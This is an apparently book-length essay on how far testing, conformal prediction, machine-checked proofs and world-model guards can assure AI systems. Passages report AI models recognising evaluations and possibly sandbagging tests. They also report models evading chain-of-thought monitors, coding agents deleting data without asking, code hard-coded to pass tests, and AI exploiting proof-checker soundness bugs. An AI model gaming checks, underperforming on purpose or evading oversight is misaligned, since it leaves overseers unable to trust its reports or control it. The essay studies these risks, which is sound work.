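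Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has since driven far more miles than a test fleet could, because its cars carry paying passengers. In a comparison covering 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2025, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

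These 96 million miles were too few to settle the question about deaths. Human drivers would have been involved in about one death over that distance, and even a record with no deaths would only have put the rate below 3.1 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. Injuries are common enough to allow an informative comparison after far fewer miles. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires assuming that the two go together, which is plausible but depends on how crashes happen and can't be established by counting them.

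### Bounds from the training data

Most models fail some of their tests, and a more general bound covers this case. Let R̂ be the share of n independent tests that a model fails and R its true failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012, so if a model failed 2 per cent of its tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3.2 per cent. When a model fails no tests, this bound is much weaker than 3/n, because the inequality allows for the largest possible random variation. The bound holds only if the developer fixed the model before drawing the tests.

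This last condition rules out reusing the training data. A model that had memorised its training examples would have R̂ = 0 on them and could still fail on everything else. Generalization bounds deal with this by adding a penalty for having chosen the model to fit the data. Before looking at the data, one assigns every possible model h a probability P(h), with a total of at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each h with δP(h) in place of δ gives a bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, holds for all of them at once:

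R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The bound therefore also holds for whichever model training selects. One natural choice is to assign probability 2⁻ᴷ to a model that can be described by a K-bit file. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69K, so the penalty is smaller for models that can be compressed more.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a model whose weights come at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. Here P is a distribution over weights chosen in advance, and the penalty depends on how far training has moved Q away from it:

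R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

For large models these bounds are often vacuous, meaning they only cap the failure rate at some number above 1. GPT-2's 124 million weights take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. If the training data are 8 million web documents, the penalty is about 9. Reducing it to 0.1 would require compressing the whole model to about 29 kilobytes.

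*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a compressed model of GPT-2's size predicts unseen text better than random guessing. The model's weights could vary only within a small family during training. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi and other colleagues, 2024) counts single tokens instead of whole documents, which makes the sample much larger, and obtains informative bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion weights.

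Such a bound gives less assurance than an ordinary test. It limits the error in predicting the next token, averaged over text like the training data, so a user can't judge from it whether an answer is true. Anyone who can set aside 10,000 fresh examples will get a much tighter figure from Hoeffding's inequality. Such bounds are more useful as evidence about why models with so many weights don't simply memorise their training data.

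### Conformal prediction

A doctor who consults a model would rather know how far to trust a particular answer than how often the model errs overall. Conformal prediction partly addresses this by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

It needs a trained model, n labelled examples that played no part in training, and a score s(x, y) that is high when the model finds answer y unlikely for input x. For a classifier, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y. One calculates the scores of the correct answers to the n examples and sorts them from lowest to highest. For an error rate of α, the threshold q is the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new input x is

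C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

and the guarantee is that

P(the right answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples of skin conditions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. Suppose a new patient comes from the same population as those 99. The score of the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks among all the scores. It is no higher than q if its rank is among the lowest 90, which happens 90 per cent of the time. (Ties can only increase this.)

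The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is bad. But a bad model produces longer sets, and a set containing every diagnosis is useless. The 90 per cent is an average over patients and over possible sets of examples. A method that included the right diagnosis for 95 per cent of patients with light skin and for none with dark skin would satisfy the guarantee if dark-skinned patients made up only 5 per cent of the population.

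A language model has too many possible answers to list, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes splitting an answer into separate claims and deleting the least certain ones. The method uses answers that people have already checked to set the threshold for deletion, so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability. In the experiments, this probability could be set at 80 to 90 per cent while keeping most of the original text. This guarantee too requires new questions to resemble the old ones, and the deletions may remove a qualification that made a careful answer useful.

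### Inputs that differ from the tests

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents the view, held by engineers who build critical systems, that testing a trained model gives no strong assurance, partly because tests can cover only a fraction of the possible examples in feasible time. Low coverage alone doesn't weaken the bounds in this section, because ten thousand random draws limit the failure rate to 0.0003 whether there are a million possible inputs or 10¹⁵⁰. The objection is much stronger under distribution shift.

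Suppose that a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 3 in 10,000 of the test distribution. It still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If that kind of input rises to 10 per cent of what the model receives, the model will fail 10 per cent of the time. The 3/n bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the test distribution. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued that ordinary software is only ever reliable in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from results in another.

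In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and some Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites the incident as an example of self-driving vehicles failing in unfamiliar conditions. Waymo halted operations for the day, and its remote staff appear to have been unable to keep up. A bound on the average failure rate per mile may still hold when cars fail together like this, but an operator who had planned for failures spread over months would have too few people on duty.

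An attacker looks for the failures that random sampling misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, covers prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or message. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks in one set of automated tests, up from 96.23 per cent. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts with the same chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Real attackers do better than that calculation suggests, since they learn from each attempt. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI therefore also reports results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it resists them all. This is a better measure, though it still covers only the attackers that OpenAI used.

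A failure rate can also obscure rare, severe failures, because it counts a spelling mistake and a deleted database equally. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and graded any misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received none at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

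By the 3/n rule, no flags in 54,218 tasks implies a rate below about one in 18,000. A company that ran a million such tasks a day could still have up to about 55 cases a day. This estimate assumes that the monitor recognises every case and that the company's tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

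### Models that recognise a test

All the bounds so far assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Engineers rarely have to worry about this with an aircraft component, but language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Some state it in their chain of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples. Apollo, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than elsewhere. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) described similar awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

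Signs that models are aware of being tested have since become more common. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI found them in 9.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76 per cent in the original tasks, which staff had given to several models. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

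OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the earlier model. Scores on some biology tests fell slightly, while one outside group found large improvements. The best guess of Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is that the model recognized the tests and did worse on them, whether or not by choice. Different test designs could also explain the disagreement.

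A simple model of the effect shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. Only (1 − a)n of the tests are then informative, so after a clean run the bound becomes

p < 3/((1 − a)n)

With a = 0.411, that is 5.1/n, and a tester could compensate by running 70 per cent more tests. But this assumes that the model recognises tests at random. A test of whether a model will steal a password has to offer it one, which may look more like a test than routine work does. If the model recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, passing any number of tests puts no limit on its failure rate in use. The true value of a is also unknown, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

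A model can be aware of a test without changing its behaviour, and OpenAI has some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's improvement isn't just a response to being tested. When its researchers kept only the coding tasks in which neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level-3 flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't mention still might.

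Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Monitoring actual use requires no simulation, but it can miss failures and detects them only after they have happened. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring.

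## Checking each output instead of the model

Every bound from testing is a prediction of how a model will behave, so it can fail if the model behaves differently in use. That prediction is unnecessary if each answer comes with a proof that a computer can check. In generate-and-check, an untrusted model proposes a program or a proof, and a small trusted program accepts or rejects it. The CompCert compiler checks the output of its register allocator this way. The guarantee applies to the accepted output, so it holds even if the model is unreliable, deceptive or aware of being tested.

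With a checker, a weak model takes longer to produce an acceptable answer, but the answers that pass are still correct. Suppose a model finds a proof of some statement in only 1 per cent of its attempts. Its first answer will nearly always be wrong. Someone with a checker can let it try 300 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. However, no checker can guarantee that the model will ever produce an acceptable answer.

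A set of tests can also serve as the checker, but then a program only has to pass those tests. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, and reports that it contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, so a program could not pass by hard-coding values for particular tests.

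### What a proof checker does

Proof assistants worked by generate-and-check long before language models existed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (2026) traces the design to two early systems called LCF, from Stanford and Edinburgh. A person, or a search program called a tactic, constructs the proof, and a small kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a wrong step. Rocq has this structure, and so does Lean, which de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013. When a language model constructs the proof instead, the same kernel checks it.

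Here is a complete Lean program with a proof about it:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 2 * n

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, double n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a function that doubles a natural number. The theorem states that for every n there is some k with double n = 2k, so the result is always even. The last line is the proof, a pair consisting of a value for k and a proof that this value works.

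Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a program never adds a number to a date. The kernel confirms that n is a natural number and substitutes it for k, which gives the claim double n = 2 * n. The word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves only that a thing equals itself, so the kernel replaces double n with its definition, finds 2 * n on both sides and accepts the proof. If a model had proposed `⟨n + 1, rfl⟩`, the two sides would have been 2 * n and 2 * (n + 1), and Lean would have rejected the proof. The check covers every natural number because n stands for any of them.

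### Fermat and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in a margin around 1637, and a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. The version published in 1995 has 129 pages.

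Anthropic has now produced a proof that a computer can check. In a project that began in August 2026, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the length of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and people gave no mathematical guidance beyond an occasional instruction about what to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so that many agents could work in parallel. The final theorem uses 29,511 others, according to Anthropic's technical report, and a recheck covered all of them.

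Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to rely on the result, but the top-level theorem's axioms and statement still need checking. A proof could assume its conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this one depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement might also not express Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic ran a comparator, a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The proved statement matched the one in Mathlib.

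Experts already accepted Wiles's proof. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no proof until 20 November 2026. That day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

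They ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Such a proof can show that a checker applies the rules of Lean's logic properly. By another of Gödel's theorems, no one can use consistent rules of this strength to prove that those same rules never lead to a contradiction, though few mathematicians doubt that Lean's rules are consistent. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly.

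### Correct but not yet understood

Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that reading a paper line by line normally gives him a deep understanding of why the result is true. He expects that a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but he doesn't understand this one yet. According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks the proof is extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. Alpöge also admits presenting it before mastering the mathematics around it.

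Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this way of working in a statement that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. It used to be a good proxy because whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplified and explained until it was fit for a textbook. Now companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work behind them. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

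Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb, and interpreting an AI's proof may likewise take many mathematicians. This is a good argument against demanding that one person understand everything. But people wrote the classification, so somebody presumably understood each part at the time. The interpreters of the Riemann proof have to start without anyone who has understood its parts, and the medallists worry that too few people will want to do this work.

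None of this makes the theorem less certain. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, a mathematician could safely use it in another proof without knowing why it is true, but would need to understand the proof to see what else its method could solve. People who use software mostly want correct results, such as files that decompress correctly, and seldom ask why the algorithm works.

### Proofs about software in use

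Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. De Moura reports that the new version passed the library's existing tests, and that Claude then proved that, at every compression level, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covered only files smaller than a gibibyte, a limit Claude had chosen to make the proof work. In Lean's June 2026 slides, the theorem lets the caller choose the limit. De Moura concedes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system and has a clear written standard.

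Anthropic and Theorem, a firm that specialises in verifying programs, tried to verify software libraries already in use. Such libraries often come with fuzz tests, which run a function on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test implies a specification that no input crashes the function. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and tried to prove that the code met them. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude succeeded for 239 entry points, the places where a caller passes data in, across 123 open-source libraries.

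The property is that these entry points don't crash under the conditions stated in each proof. The proofs, which Rocq checked, cover compiled RISC-V code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They assume that the program is single-threaded, includes all its libraries in one file and runs in a simplified model of Linux.

The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One let a counter fall below zero, which could make a decompressor write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and fuzz tests rarely try files that large. The work also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions.

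Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project specifies a more demanding property, secrecy, because a messaging app that never crashes could still reveal its users' messages. The project covers core parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs show that messages stay confidential, that users are talking to the right person, and that a temporary break-in to a device exposes only a limited part of a conversation. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed every one, and agents powered by Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs in Lean. The work took four weeks.

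The code is a compiled program for 64-bit Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million more that connect it to the program's individual instructions. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, these proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that have to be right, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still three times the length of the seL4 kernel. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations work, and they don't cover the rest of the app.

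DeepMind found no new flaws in Signal's code. To check that its method could distinguish good code from bad, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy. The system proved the altered version insecure both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the specifications, because specifications that missed half of all such bugs would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both.

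Proofs like these have become much cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports on a 2026 project in which AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems on cryptographic code, at an estimated few dollars per line of code. seL4's proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. Cryptographic routines have published standards and are easier to specify than a kernel like seL4, so this comparison slightly overstates the fall in cost. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the Signal proofs cost.

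### How an accepted proof can mislead

Lean accepts the following theorem about the doubling function:

```lean
theorem double_is_seven (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : double n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

The proof is correct, but the theorem is worthless because its hypothesis, h, is that n is smaller than itself. No number satisfies this, so the theorem applies to no number. Nobody would write this by accident, but two assumptions in a long specification can contradict each other in a way that is much harder to spot, and the kernel would also accept theorems proved from them.

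A definition can also differ from what its name suggests. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A programmer might prove that `balance - amount ≥ 0` and conclude that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. But the formula holds for all natural numbers, even a balance of 3 and a withdrawal of 5. This is one reason it matters that the Fermat and Riemann proofs build on Mathlib, whose definitions many mathematicians have read and used.

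A mathematical model can also differ from the thing it describes, which had already caused problems for CompCert. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance checks. Category Labs' engineers later needed a second proof to show that the real C++ function behaves like the model. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing Lean's verified zlib and finding a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program needs.

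Such cases lead to arguments about what a vendor has promised. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a company known for verified code. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The reply is plausible, since Fonseca and colleagues saw the same pattern in distributed systems, but a customer who installs the library also gets the unverified parts.

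A bug in the checker is worse because it can affect every theorem at once. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one proof of a contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Under this conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. According to Openwall (2026), a security site, both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

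According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the kernel handled one kind of nested data type incompletely, which let a malicious program get a false proof past the type checker, even when people used the comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together by accident, but here someone could design an input to defeat each checker in turn, so a second checker is less reassuring.

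It was the second kernel bug in a week. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 describe the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the comparator did protect against that one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

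Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about bugs in Coq depends on the developer being honest, so it is much weaker for proofs that AI writes. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, it also rewards exploiting a bug in the checker, and a search over millions of attempts is a good way to find one. Openwall quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The Riemann proof's certifiers evidently prepared for this, since they used checkers that had been proved correct and did not give those checkers the original source files.

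A proof checker's kernel is small, but some widely used checkers, such as the eBPF verifier, receive no proof and have to analyse the program themselves, which takes far more code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier. They also found that the Rust compiler could accept a program in Rust's safe subset that used memory it had already freed, even though Rust is meant to prevent memory errors.

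### What "verified" should mean

The proofs that ETV Bharat reported cover selected properties of one library, compiled for one kind of processor, but the article's full headline says AI has proved that Signal's and WhatsApp's encryption works. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), the programmer Alperen Keles argues that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and always name the property proved.

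When people heard that CompCert or seL4 was verified, Keles writes, they assumed that the proved properties were not trivial. This was reasonable because experts had spent years on the proofs and staked their reputations on them, and other researchers had reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what reviewers can examine. Keles also finds a bug report easier to trust than a proof, because one failing input is enough to show a bug, whereas a claim about all inputs can fail if a single definition is wrong. The Ethereum Foundation's announcement of proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, is an example of a careful claim. It lists what readers still have to trust, including the processor model, the tools that translate code into Lean and the theorem statements themselves.

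De Moura goes further and wants engineers to rebuild the foundations of modern software with proofs, starting with cryptography and then moving to compression, databases, file parsers and compilers. The main work would then be writing specifications. To make this easier, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. Insertion sort, for example, could define what a much faster sorting routine has to return. He also expects verified components to be safe to combine, whereas components that each pass their tests may still fail when combined.

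I think this plan can work only if it satisfies Keles's rule. Two proved components fit together only if the first is proved to do what the second relies on. A database that relies on a parser to return the right record gains little from a proof that the parser never crashes. De Moura's claim in February 2026 that a proof "cannot be gamed" was too strong, as the Collatz case showed five months later. But the bugs in Lean were specific, so its developers could fix them and then recheck old proofs. There is no comparable fix for a test suite that a program has learned to satisfy.

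Keles and de Moura are both optimistic about the lower layers of software, but they disagree about how far up the method can go. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. All of de Moura's targets are lower-layer software, like the database.

### Requests without a specification

Models are now very good at writing programs and proving that they meet a specification when someone else supplies it. In Yao's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote programs with valid Lean proofs for 95 per cent of 423 specifications, with up to 50 calls to the model for each.

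Models do less well when they first have to work out what a program should do. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of real programs containing 21 known bugs. When the model looked for bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, it found all 21 if it was given the rule that the code violated, and 8 if it had to infer the rule from the code. Ordinary code review by an agent found 20 with the rules and 11 without them.

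Newer models are closing the gap. In code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Among the nine bugs that no model recognised, the number found still rose from none to five.

Translating a rule from plain language into logic introduces its own errors. Suppose a clinic wants software that never books overlapping appointments. One formal version of this rule requires each appointment to end before the next begins, so a doctor could never see one patient from 9:00 to 9:30 and another from 9:30 to 10:00. Another version also allows an appointment to end exactly when the next begins. A model could prove a program correct for either version, but the proof wouldn't show which one the clinic meant.

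Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in the project went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but checking the specification of a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Setting the formal text beside an English version helped. The reviewers still found checking the specification much easier than checking the whole argument by hand.

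A model can also write the specification, but if nobody reviews it, the proof shows only that the model's output matches its own specification. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on AlphaProof Code, compares this in Xataka to an AI taking exams it wrote itself. DeepMind addressed this by having experts read every specification, which is feasible for one important library but hardly for every chatbot request.

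Most of those requests have no formal specification to review. If a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, a program can check that the clauses cited in the summary exist and that the rent adds up, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether the summary omits the clause this tenant most needed to know about.

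## Proving a system safe against a model of its surroundings

It is easy to write down that a car must not hit anything, whereas nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary of a lease good. But whether a car's output is safe depends on its surroundings. Braking hard works on a dry road and may do very little on ice. A safety proof for a car, a robot or a power grid therefore needs a model of the system's surroundings, called a world model, and the proof is only as reliable as that model is accurate.

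### A guard that brakes

Suppose a neural network drives a car and nobody has proved anything about the network. Engineers put a guard between the network and the controls, a small program that measures the clear road ahead and can override the network. The guard never lets the car exceed 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and it brakes fully as soon as the clear distance falls to some limit D. The engineers have to choose D so that the car can't hit a stationary obstacle.

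They assume that the brakes take full effect within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by at least 6 m/s every second. During the delay the car covers at most 10 metres. It then needs 20/6 = 3.3 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, which adds 33.3 metres. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration b, the formula is

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2b)

If D is slightly above 43.3 metres, the car always stops in time. The proof doesn't depend on what the network does, so the engineers can replace the network without redoing the proof.

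On ice, the brakes may slow the car at only 2 m/s². The car then needs 10 + 100 = 110 metres to stop, and with a guard set to 43.3 metres it would hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its assumption that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² is false in this case.

The engineers could set D to 110 metres everywhere, but then the car would hardly move in a town. They could also add a monitor that detects ice and lowers the speed limit to 12 m/s, so that the car can stop on ice in 42 metres. This works only if the monitor detects the ice before the car has to brake.

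Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend designs of this kind. Engineers who certify flight controls expect to understand the critical components almost completely, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI. Under their "dependability perspective", designers therefore trust the AI as little as possible and rely on guards around it. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness perspective", which aims for confidence in the AI component itself, and expect most real systems to need some of both.

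People also learn more from testing a guard they understand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that n hours without a failure, taken alone, give only even odds of another n. But if engineers are already 95 per cent confident, from the design and the proofs, that the guard has no critical faults, testing has to address only the remaining 5 per cent of doubt. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure then make another 10n likely, so 10,000 hours of testing can give an operator the confidence needed for the first 100,000 hours of service. The first year's record also helps to justify the second. This calculation may not apply to AI components, because nobody can explain in enough detail why they should work.

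The hardest task for the car's guard is measuring how much of the road is clear. Radar can detect a wall, but distinguishing a child from a plastic bag usually takes a trained network, so the guard relies on the kind of component it was meant to protect against. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different kinds of perception, layering guards so that simpler ones check more complex ones, and defining very narrow operating conditions. These measures make the guard less dependent on AI, but they don't remove the dependence, and two different sensors can still fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

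### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this approach to AI in general. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model of the system's surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

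For the car, the world model is the laws of motion and the figures for the brakes, the specification is that the car never hits an obstacle, and the verifier is whoever or whatever checks the arithmetic. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong, but the AI itself does not have to be interpretable.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm never happens. If the world model gives a probability for each road surface, and at most 1 in 10,000 emergency stops takes place on a surface too slippery for braking at 6 m/s², then the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 10,000 per emergency stop. If nobody can derive such a bound, a computer can estimate the probability by simulating many stops. The estimate approaches the model's true value as the number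 of runs grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour is still untested. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and that bound may be zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

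World models have their own scale. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited at level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics at level 4. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a cruder one of the people around it.

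A guarantee should also reflect doubts about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the car's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any tenth of a second. Over an hour of driving, which is 36,000 steps, the formula guarantees only a 96.5 per cent probability of safety. The true figure is probably higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a crash.

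Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a monitor that compares the world model with what happens. If the two differ, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state, because just switching off a car's controller at speed, for example, would be dangerous. An operator can also approve the AI for a limited time, so that the verifier only has to cover a shorter period.

### The claim that only proof will do

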